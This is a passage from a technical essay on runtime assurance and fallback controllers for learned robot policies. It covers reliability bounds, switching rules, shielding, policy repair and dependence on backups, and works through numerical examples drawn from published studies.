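Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why failures can be correlated even when two systems have nothing in common. Some situations are hard for any design. If one system fails, the situation is more likely to be a hard one, so the other system is more likely to fail too. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands will therefore usually fail together more often than once in a million.

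Suppose the lamp in the second room is out in one run in ten. The learned policy always fails in the dark and fails in one lit run in nine, so its overall success probability is 0.80. The backup always succeeds in the light and succeeds nine times in ten in the dark, so tests from the doorway give 0.99, the value used above. But half of the learned policy's failures happen in the dark. If the module catches dark and lit failures equally often, the backup succeeds in only 95 per cent of the failing runs it takes over. Even though every figure in the test report was correct, the whole task then succeeds with probability 0.9494, just below its target.

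Engineers can measure q properly by saving the robot's state at each alarm and starting the backup from there. To support a q of 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence, the backup must succeed after 299 real alarms in a row. The degraded policy produces 190 real alarms in 1,000 runs, so it needs about 1,600 runs. The original policy fails 16 times in 1,000 runs, so it would need nearly 20,000. These figures assume that future alarms will resemble those in the test.

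A proof about the backup can also give a value for q. Littlewood and Rushby developed their argument after one of them helped assess the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its primary system had about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults. Assessors can estimate the probability that such a system contains any fault, instead of how often it fails. Multiplying this by the primary system's failure probability gives an upper bound on the probability that both fail. Hard situations don't invalidate the multiplication, because a system without faults handles those too.

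If engineers believe the proof for the wall-following backup has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, they can set q to 0.99 even for the worst runs, as long as the proof covers every state in which the module may switch. But this 0.99 describes the engineers' confidence in the design. If the proof is wrong, the robot's owners could see the backup fail in every dark room, even if 99 per cent of designs with similar proofs work.

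### From averages to every entry state

Even a correct q may be an average over entry states, and the same is true of the other three numbers. The contract, and therefore the theorem, requires a probability that holds from every entry state.

Suppose the module catches only half of the failures in runs that start at the left edge of the doorway, where a pillar blocks the camera, and every failure in runs that start elsewhere in the doorway. If one run in ten starts at the left edge, the average d is 0.95, as in the example that met the target, but p′ from the left edge is only 0.899. The first room's contract allows its policy to finish at the left edge every time. After retraining it might do so, and the whole task would then succeed with probability 0.870.

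The formula still gives a valid bound if engineers use the lowest s, d and q and the highest f found at any entry state, because it rises with s, d and q and falls with f. The bound may be pessimistic, since these worst values may belong to different entry states.

In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when a system relies on averages. They train policies for separate rooms and then compute a plan for moving between them. The plan changes where the robot enters each room, so in the worst case the accuracy of a room's model during training is unrelated to its accuracy in use. They prove that the training results still carry over, with a correction factor, if training covers all the places where the robot will enter. The factor is the largest ratio between how often an entry state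 occurs in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and 100 states, it is almost 14,000.

Delgrange and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulated grid of rooms with moving opponents, and scored each success lower the longer it took. In a grid of nine rooms, for an agent with three lives, the model predicted an average score of 0.43, but the test runs averaged 0.01. With one life, the figures were 0.14 and 0.08. They call the predictions close, which is hard to accept for the agent with three lives. Changed entry states may not be the only cause of the gap, because their models of the individual rooms were also rough.

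A certificate can replace the averages. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train each policy together with a function that gives every state a nonnegative score. The score is at most 1 in every entry state and at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ > 1, and it falls on average at each step until the robot reaches its target. Such a score climbs from 1 to λ with probability at most 1/λ, so the policy reaches its target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ from every entry state. A λ of 62.5 gives the 0.984 that each room needs. Žikelić and colleagues also prove a tighter bound and combine the certified probabilities along a graph of subtasks much like the high-level model.

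The method needs a mathematical model of the robot and its disturbances, including the polished floor. The certificate also does not cover deadlines. If the score falls by at least ε per step on average, the robot reaches the target or a score above λ within 1/ε steps on average. This average is a poor basis for a deadline because, without further information, keeping the risk of lateness to 1 per cent requires a deadline of 100/ε steps.

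### How late the module can switch

The backup also needs enough time to finish. The latest moment to switch is the subtask's time horizon minus the longest time the backup could need. For the wall-following backup in the second room, that is 60 − 40 = 20 seconds. Monitoring delays make the cutoff earlier. If the monitor checks every 2 seconds and each check takes 1 second, the last useful check starts at 18 seconds.

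This limit is part of the definition of d, which counts only failures that the module catches in time. A detector might catch 95 per cent of failures by the end of a run but only 85 per cent in the first 20 seconds. The guarantee then uses d = 0.85, and the whole task succeeds with probability 0.937.

Time saved in one room can be used in the next. Suppose the whole crossing has a deadline of 180 seconds. The third room needs 60 seconds and the second room's backup needs 40, so the module can switch to that backup as late as 80 seconds after the crossing starts. A robot that reaches the second room after 35 seconds can therefore give the learned policy 45 seconds there instead of 20. Assume that is long enough for the detector to reach its 95 per cent catch rate.

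A guarantee must weight the benefit of this extra time by the minimum probability that the robot has it. Suppose the first policy finishes within 35 seconds with probability at least 0.90 from every entry state, and within 60 seconds with probability at least 0.984. The bound for the whole task is then (0.90 × 0.988 + 0.084 × 0.968) × 0.984, or about 0.955, which is enough. This calculation requires splitting the second doorway in the high-level model into two places, one for early arrival and one for late arrival.

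Sprague and Ögren's timer, set to 20 seconds, would catch every stall, but not a slide into the lava after 10 seconds. It would also interrupt slow runs that would have succeeded. If it raises d to 0.98 and f to 0.50, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.959. The false alarms barely lower the probability of success, but they make the crossings take longer.

All of this relies on 40 seconds being a true upper bound. Burns and Littlewood discuss the same problem for computing time in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. The longest measured time can be shorter than the true worst case, while a sound analysis of the program and hardware gives a figure above the true worst case, sometimes far above it. If the slowest of 100 test runs with the wall-following backup took 34 seconds, a designer might let the module switch as late as 26 seconds. A run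 that switched at 26 seconds and needed another 38 would reach the door 4 seconds late.

These systems run a complex program and a simple one on the same job simultaneously, on separate hardware, and miss a deadline only if both programs do. A robot lacks this advantage because it can't make two attempts to cross a room at the same time, so its backup has only the time that the learned policy leaves.

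### When the backup ends somewhere else

Suppose the second room's backup can't reach the next doorway on the polished floor, but can bring the robot to a side door. That doesn't restore the room's contract. With the same s, f and d as before, the robot reaches the normal exit with probability 0.76 and the module switches with probability 0.23. If the backup reaches the side door 99 times in 100, the room has three outcomes:

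| Outcome in the second room | Probability |
|---|---|
| Learned policy reaches the next doorway | 0.76 |
| Backup reaches the side door | 0.228 |
| Failure | 0.012 |

The original high-level model has no place for the side door. Everything except the normal exit counts as failure, so the whole task would get a bound of only 0.736. Adding the side door to the model as a separate place lets the planner look for another route from there. If two corridors lead from the side door to the goal, and the robot gets through each with probability at least 0.985, the detour succeeds with probability 0.970. The whole task then succeeds with this probability:

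> 0.984 × (0.76 × 0.984 + 0.228 × 0.970) ≈ 0.953

The robot meets its target even though the second room's contract is still broken, but only if the detour succeeds with probability at least 0.956. A detour with success probability 0.9 would give the whole task a success probability of only 0.938. The corridors also need contracts whose entry sets contain the side door and whose horizons fit into the remaining time.

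The whole task's success probability after a detour can be calculated before the robot drives it. Neary and colleagues arranged the same six rooms into four labyrinths and reused the trained policies in each. For the fourth labyrinth, the model found a route and predicted that it would meet the 0.95 target before the robot had moved there.

If there is no side door, the backup might return the robot to the first doorway to try again. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.76 and leads to another attempt with probability 0.228. With unlimited attempts, the robot eventually crosses the second room with probability 0.76 / (1 − 0.228), or 0.984, exactly what the original contract required. With a limit on the number of attempts, the whole task succeeds as follows:

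| Attempts allowed in the second room | Whole task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.736 |
| 2 | 0.903 |
| 3 | 0.942 |
| 4 | 0.950 |

Four attempts are just enough. If each can take 60 seconds, including the way back, the second room alone could take four minutes, so a robot with a deadline of 180 seconds can't use this plan. The calculation is also valid only if the learned policy has the same chance of success on every attempt, which it won't have if the lamp is out. The theorem covers this case because the condition of the lamp is part of the entry state. A policy that always fails in the dark has a contract probability of zero unless the entry set excludes dark rooms.

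Adding outcomes also makes the worst case harder to calculate. Suppose that a robot starting from the left of the doorway reaches the normal exit with probability 0.76 and the side door with probability 0.23, while from the right the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.09. From either side, the probability of reaching neither exit is 0.01, and the whole task succeeds with probability at least 0.955. But a model that stores the lowest probability of each outcome separately would record 0.76 and 0.09 and treat the missing 0.15 as failure, which lowers the bound to 0.82. Engineers can avoid this by treating the left and right of the doorway as separate places, or by calculating the success probability of the whole remaining route from each entry state before taking the minimum.

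## What fallbacks cost in performance and how the cost is reduced

A robot can meet the guarantee for the whole task and still be slow. The deadline for crossing the three rooms is 180 seconds, so a crossing that takes 170 seconds with fallbacks meets it, as does one that takes 90 seconds without them. Some of the delay is necessary for safety. Engineers can reduce the rest, which comes from an overly cautious switching rule, a slow backup or a learned policy that keeps triggering takeovers.

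### Kinds of cost

Switching too early replaces the learned policy while it would still have performed well. SOTER's rule switches to the backup 3.76 metres from the wall, even if the policy was about to brake, although the vehicle can stop in 2 metres. The vehicle loses time both because the switch is early and because the backup is slower. These effects multiply, so an early switch loses almost no time if the backup is nearly as fast as the policy.

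Repeated switching can add to the loss. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) simulated a neural network driving a car round a roundabout at 8 m/s and onto a frictionless patch of road. With the network alone, the car skidded out of its lane but never slowed below 5.2 m/s. When a safety controller intervened, the car returned to its lane but slowed to 1.2 m/s. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of switching from that of braking.

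Zhou and colleagues also prove a bound on the cost of takeovers in a run of H steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learned policy is the best possible one for the task. If ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities that the safety controller steps in at least once, twice and three times, then:

> extra cost ≤ ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

The extra cost can't grow with the square of the run's length, contrary to their conclusion, because H steps that cost at most 1 each add at most H. A simpler and tighter bound is ε₁H. In their deterministic setting, a run without a takeover is identical to what the policy would have done alone, so only runs with a takeover can cost more. With H = 100 and probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, this bound gives 10, whereas the published one gives about 114. Repeated switching may well be harmful, but the theorem doesn't show that it is worse than one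 long takeover.

Fallbacks also take time to compute. In the driving experiment, the network took 0.0003 seconds on average to choose a command, while the safety controller took 0.39 seconds to find a safe one. The car needed a command every 0.03 seconds. A simulator can be paused during the search, but a real car at 8 m/s would travel about 3 metres.

Finally, building the backup and its switching rule takes work, but a team can spread that work over many policies. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues point out that engineers need to compute a safety filter, which replaces only unsafe actions, just once as long as the machine and its unsafe states stay the same. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes one filter that protected a human operator, a weak learned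 policy and a strong one, without overriding the strong policy unnecessarily.

A single metric can hide most of these performance losses. For example, a robot that often stops unnecessarily can still have an excellent safety record. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends reporting delays, false alarms, safety margins, task success and recovery success.

### How much of the learned policy's advantage survives

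For performance on the task itself, a simple measure compares the combined system with each controller running alone:

> retained advantage = (backup alone − combination) / (backup alone − learned policy alone)

The quantities can be times, energy use or anything else that should be low. The result is 100 per cent if the combination is as good as the learned policy and 0 if it is only as good as the backup. SOTER's drone flew its circuit in 14 seconds, against 10 for the untrusted controller and 24 for the backup, so it retained 10 seconds of the untrusted controller's 14-second advantage, or about 71 per cent. Sprague and Ögren's pendulum retained 54 per cent of the network's advantage in time and 84 per cent of its advantage in impulse.

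These figures don't show that the drone has a better switching rule than the pendulum. The two pendulum figures differ by 30 points, even with the same controllers and task, because one measures time and the other effort. The reference points also differ, since the pendulum's network finished properly by itself, whereas the drone's untrusted controller sometimes hit obstacles. Its time of 10 seconds may therefore not be achievable safely.

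The measure also doesn't reflect improvements to the backup. Suppose switching takes no time and each controller flies the drone at its own constant speed. The untrusted controller must then have flown five-sevenths of the route, or 71 per cent, which equals the retained advantage. If engineers install a backup that can fly the circuit alone in 18 seconds, and the controllers divide the route as before, the circuit takes 12.3 seconds instead of 14. The retained advantage is still 71 per cent because the backup's own time has also fallen.

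The measure becomes meaningless when the two controllers are almost equally good. For example, with its best pendulum policy, CALF-Wrapper "retained" about 530 per cent of a tiny advantage. The measure works best for comparing switching rules on one machine, with the same learned policy and backup.

Many papers instead report the share of time the untrusted controller is active. In the drone example, that would be only 51 per cent, because the backup takes longer to fly its part of the route. The loss of performance can therefore be modest even when this share is low.

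### Recomputing the margin during the run

One way to avoid switching too early is to calculate the reachable set while the robot is moving. Unlike SOTER's rule, an online calculation can start from the robot's current position and speed, allowing for measurement errors, and follow only the command that the learned policy has proposed. This gives a smaller reachable set, so the policy can keep control for longer.

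In the wall example with checks every 0.1 seconds, suppose the policy is holding the speed at 4 m/s. The speed reading may be off by 0.1 m/s and the distance reading by 0.05 metres. The vehicle covers at most 0.82 metres in the 0.2 seconds before the backup is certain to act, then needs at most 2.10 metres to stop. With the distance error included, the module has to switch to the backup at 2.97 metres. With the same errors, a rule that allows for every command has to switch at 3.95 metres. The shorter distance is safe only if the policy can't change its command without another check.

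Slow computation can cancel the gain. If each calculation takes 0.2 seconds, the module can check only every 0.2 seconds, and the switching distance rises to at least 3.79 metres.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work on this approach. Bak and colleagues used reachable sets to contain untrusted controllers in 2011, and Musau and colleagues computed them online for machine-learning controllers in 2022.

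Miller and colleagues also warn against the common mistake of switching only when the reachable set touches an unsafe state, instead of when it leaves the recoverable set. At a steady 4 m/s, a module that made this mistake and looked 0.2 seconds ahead would not switch until the vehicle was 0.8 metres from the wall, too late to stop.

### Learning the switching rule

Miller and colleagues treat the choice of switching rule as an optimisation problem instead of calculating a margin. A rule could score one point for each step under the untrusted controller, with later points discounted by a factor γ per step. They look for the rule that scores the most points without ever letting the system enter an unsafe state.

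Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a total, but it doesn't enforce a condition such as "never". Miller and colleagues therefore add a penalty for entering an unsafe state:

> penalty = r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

Here r_max is the highest reward for one step and n is the number of states in a finite, deterministic model of the machine. No run can earn more than r_max/(1 − γ). If a rule that depends only on the current state ever leads to an unsafe state, it does so in fewer than n steps, because after that the run can only repeat states it has already visited. Even after that much discounting, the penalty exceeds everything the run could earn, so the total is negative. A safe rule never scores below zero, so if any safe rule exists, the highest-scoring rule is safe, and no other safe rule earns more.

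For γ = 0.995 and a model with a million states, the penalty would have about 2,180 digits. Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum number of steps in a training run. With 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,500.

They then trained a small neural network to do the switching in five simulated tasks, and compared it with a rule that calculates reachable sets online. Each percentage is an average over 100 randomised scenarios, while the times come from separate runs:

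| Task | Use of untrusted controller, learned rule | Use of untrusted controller, reachability rule | Time per decision, learned rule | Time per decision, reachability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 65% | 20% | 4 ms | 5–11 ms |
| Vehicle following another in circles | 57% | 7% | 3–4 ms | 38–40 ms |
| The same with an obstacle | 53% | 78% | 3–4 ms | 92–97 ms |
| Aircraft following another among buildings | 89% | 48% | 3–4 ms | 178–193 ms |
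| Four vehicles following one | 47% | 54% | 6 ms | 876 ms |

Neither rule broke the safety condition in the randomised scenarios. The learned rule was much faster and used the untrusted controller more in three tasks, but less in the other two. Miller and colleagues attribute those two results to training that produced a safe rule but not the best one.

The safety theorem covers only the optimal switching rule, and the trained network may fall short of it. The switching module, which engineers are supposed to be able to trust in a Simplex architecture, is therefore another unverified network. A hundred runs without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the trained rule is safe in at least about 97 per cent of such scenarios.

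The optimal rule may also depend on the untrusted controller in a way that Simplex is meant to avoid. Suppose the learned policy can drive quickly across a narrow bridge between two patches of lava, but the backup would brake, slide sideways and fall in. The bridge is outside the recoverable set, so a conventional rule never allows the robot onto it. The optimal rule allows it if the policy always gets across in the model. Safety then depends on the policy behaving as modelled, and retraining the policy invalidates the rule.

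Using the untrusted controller more doesn't necessarily improve performance. When Miller and colleagues instead rewarded the following car for staying in the right place behind the leader, the trained rule used the untrusted controller only 6 per cent of the time, down from 65 per cent.

They also show that there may be no best rule if the machine must eventually reach a goal. Suppose a robot earns points for collecting objects in a room and must visit the door once. It could always earn slightly more by going later, but if it keeps postponing the visit, it never goes. A deadline solves this in a finite, deterministic model because the visit then has a latest possible time.

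### Recovering in the direction of the goal

A better switching rule doesn't reduce the time lost once the backup is in control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) uses the learned policy whenever the backup could still recover after the learned policy's next action. Otherwise the backup acts, without regard to the task. In the second room, the backup might brake to a stop before every patch of lava.

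*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces that fixed response with a short search. A planner compares sequences of actions over the next few steps, considering only those that leave the backup able to recover. It chooses the sequence with the highest expected reward, using the learned policy's estimates for what happens after the last step. For example, if the robot is heading for the lava and can safely either brake or veer left, the planner can choose to veer left because the door is on that side.

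Errors in the reward estimates can make the robot choose a poor route, but they can't make an unrecoverable sequence acceptable. But the search takes computing time and still needs a valid backup. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that these methods also need a description of the safe states.

*JEPA-Shield* (2026) applies a similar idea to a diffusion planner, which generates candidate plans by gradually removing random noise. Each plan must have a valid stopping manoeuvre attached. If the check rejects a plan, the robot falls back on the last manoeuvre that passed, as in Black-Box Simplex. The planner combines its candidates into a weighted average and checks that too, because the average of a plan that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right may go straight through the obstacle.

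*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) keeps choosing actions more separate from checking their safety. A learned model ranks the possible actions, a shield designed for the particular robot rejects unsafe ones, and a series of fallbacks is available if needed. The ranking can be changed without modifying the shield.

### Retraining the policy after a takeover

Engineers can also improve the learned policy so that it triggers fewer takeovers. In the original Simplex architecture, the backup keeps control until someone re-enables the other controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use this time to retrain the network:

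1. While the backup drives, the network continues to propose commands, but the robot doesn't carry them out.
2. A simulation predicts where each proposed command would have taken the robot one step later.
3. The network receives a large penalty if the backup couldn't have recovered from there, and the usual reward for the task otherwise.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the network.
5. Control returns when the robot is far enough from the switching boundary, or when a simulation predicts that the network won't trigger another takeover soon.

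They tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its backup braked, turned in a random safe direction and drove on. In 10,000 runs, the backup took over in 456, and it was in control for about 71,000 steps, each of which produced one update. They then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting positions:

| Outcome | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
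|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Would have triggered a takeover | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

At first, the rover took fewer dangerous actions but ran out of time more often, which would breach the progress condition instead of the safety condition. By the end, dangerous actions and timeouts had both become less common. Even so, a success rate of 0.970 would not meet the 0.984 required by the contract for one of the three rooms.

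Phan and colleagues report that 3 million further steps of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 updates. A likely reason is that takeovers concentrate training on situations the network handles badly. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the table doesn't show how well the improvement would carry over to another room.

Phan and colleagues' second example is an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin is dangerous because the device can't remove it, so the backup turns off the pump. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, and it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 tests but never did so after retraining.

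The average total reward rose from 824 to 2,402, but most of this increase came from longer runs. The tests stopped at the first unrecoverable action, after 217 steps on average, whereas the retrained network completed all 500. Reward per step rose by only about a quarter. The simulated patient also followed the same equations that the module used to judge each dose, and real patients won't match them so exactly.

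The penalty seems to be essential. In a pendulum test, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable action with the backup's action and trained the network as if it had chosen the backup's action. The trained network proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks penalized for their own bad proposals completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps.

### Repairing the policy without changing it too much

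Retraining with a new reward can damage a policy's existing skills. Zhou and colleagues limit this damage with policy repair, a two-stage method that does not require the original reward or training data.

In the first stage, the learned policy and the safety controller drive together. The policy learns to imitate the commands the car carried out, including the safety controller's corrections. The process repeats until the safety controller no longer steps in during a batch of runs. The resulting policy needs no takeovers in the test runs, but it also copies the safety controller's slow driving.

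The second stage brings the policy back towards its original behaviour. An optimiser makes small changes to the safe recorded routes to minimise the squared difference between their commands and those the original policy would have given, while keeping every route safe according to the model. The network then learns from the adjusted routes, and the process repeats.

These are the results for the roundabout:

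| Controller | Time | Lowest speed | Average distance from middle of lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no slippery patch | 11.9 s | 7.1 m/s | 0.27 m |
| Original policy | 12.6 s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m |
| Original policy with safety controller | 13.6 s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m |
| After the first stage | 13.2 s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m |
| After both stages | 12.4 s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m |

The fully repaired policy was faster than the original policy with its safety controller and stayed closer to the middle of the lane. When Zhou and colleagues removed the slippery patch, the policy from the first stage, unlike the fully repaired one, still steered inwards as if the patch were there and briefly left the lane.

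In a second task, a small car had to reach the top of a hill without arriving too fast. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average but broke the speed limit. The first stage raised the average to 89.3 steps, and the second lowered it to 84.9, removing about four-fifths of the added delay.

Neither repair makes the safety controller unnecessary. Each batch in the driving task contained only 10 runs, so even if the controller never steps in during a batch, it could still step in during up to about 26 per cent of future runs (at 95 per cent confidence).

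After any retraining, engineers have to remeasure the policy's success probability and recalibrate any statistical detector. If the network learns during a job, that probability can change before the robot reaches the next room. A team that needs a task-level guarantee could retrain a copy of the policy and install it only after testing.

### Policies that depend on their backup

A policy trained alongside a backup may never learn to avoid danger. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tested this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) by training 880 policies, with ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups. Some policies balanced a pendulum, and others docked a simulated spacecraft that had to slow as it approached and arrive at no more than 0.2 metres per second.

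Hamilton and colleagues varied the learning algorithm, the type of runtime assurance, and whether the policy received a penalty for each takeover. They tested each trained policy 100 times with runtime assurance and 100 times without. They call a policy dependent if its performance drops significantly when runtime assurance is off.

The table gives docking success for policies that trained with one of the algorithms, PPO. (The other, SAC, rarely learned to dock in the two-dimensional tests.) The switching module either simulated the backup at each step or used a recoverable set that engineers had defined in advance:

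| Task and switching module | Penalty for takeovers | Success with runtime assurance | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, simulation | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, simulation | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, simulation | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, simulation | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| Two dimensions, set defined in advance | No | 85% | 83% |
| Two dimensions, set defined in advance | Yes | 88% | 89% |

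Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with runtime assurance always carries a risk that the policy will come to depend on it, and that penalties make this less likely. Whether a policy became dependent also varied with the random seed. When policies were tested without runtime assurance, those trained without it but with penalties for unsafe states were consistently among the best.

Success rates alone may not show that a learned controller depends on runtime assurance. With the set defined in advance and no penalty, turning runtime assurance off barely changed the success rate, but the spacecraft then broke a speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. With the penalty, it did so in about 1 step out of 703.

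The more a policy depends on the fallback module, the more failures result from missed breaches. Suppose a policy completes only 34 per cent of its runs unaided, and the module misses 5 per cent of the runs that would fail. Those misses alone cause 33 failures in 1,000 runs, twice as many as the second room's contract allows. With a policy that completes 98.4 per cent unaided, the same module would miss fewer than one failure in 1,000 runs.

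The study also contains some evidence that relying heavily on the runtime assurance module is faster while the module is active. With the set defined in advance and runtime assurance on, unpenalised policies finished in 349 steps on average and penalised ones in 710, with similar success rates. The module intervened in about 242 of those 349 steps.

#### Keeping the filter in training and use

Oh and colleagues reply to the objection with a theoretical result. They consider a perfect safety filter, which replaces an action only if the action would take the machine out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe. A policy that trains and runs with this filter can earn as much long-run reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety condition.

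This is because the filter leaves every safe action unchanged. The best safe policy therefore behaves the same with or without the filter, and training can still find it. No filtered policy can do better, because every filtered policy is itself safe. A policy may still come to depend on the filter, but the result shows that this need not reduce performance if the filter is always present.

Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated car, with five random seeds per task. One filter simulated the fallback after each proposed action and accepted the action only if the car could stop safely. With this filter, the car had no safety violations during training, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of the methods without a filter. The other filter used a network's estimate of safety and allowed a few violations.

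A real backup may not produce a perfect filter. If it brakes less hard than the vehicle can, the filter has to forbid some safe actions. The theorem also concerns long-term reward, not the probability of reaching a door within 60 seconds.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding a filter only after training. In each game, two simulated four-legged robots tried to reach opposite ends of a small field, and a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Policies trained with the filter won 76.5 per cent of their games, while the best policies without one won 56 per cent. Adding the filter to finished policies raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22 percentage points, but hardly changed how often they won.

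In a second version of the game, one robot attacked and the other defended. Adding the filter after training lowered the win rate of one group of policies from 68 to 46 per cent, without making them safer. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter repeatedly propose actions that it has to override. The policies trained with it won 77.5 per cent of their games. But the filter is itself a learned approximation, and about 12 per cent of those games still included a safety violation. Wu and colleagues didn't test these policies without the filter, so the experiment doesn't show how much they depended on it.

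Recent methods differ on whether to penalise takeovers. *FAITH* (2026) trains the policy through a learned filter and adds no safety term to its reward, so the policy adapts to interventions only through their effect on the task. *Learning When to Act* (2026) uses both a safety override and a penalty. Removing both during training gave worse results on all three simulated machines, but this doesn't show which one mattered. Hamilton and colleagues' results favour a penalty if the policy may have to run without its backup, or if the module sometimes misses a breach. If the module is reliable and always present, a penalty may only teach the policy to avoid takeovers that would have barely reduced its performance.
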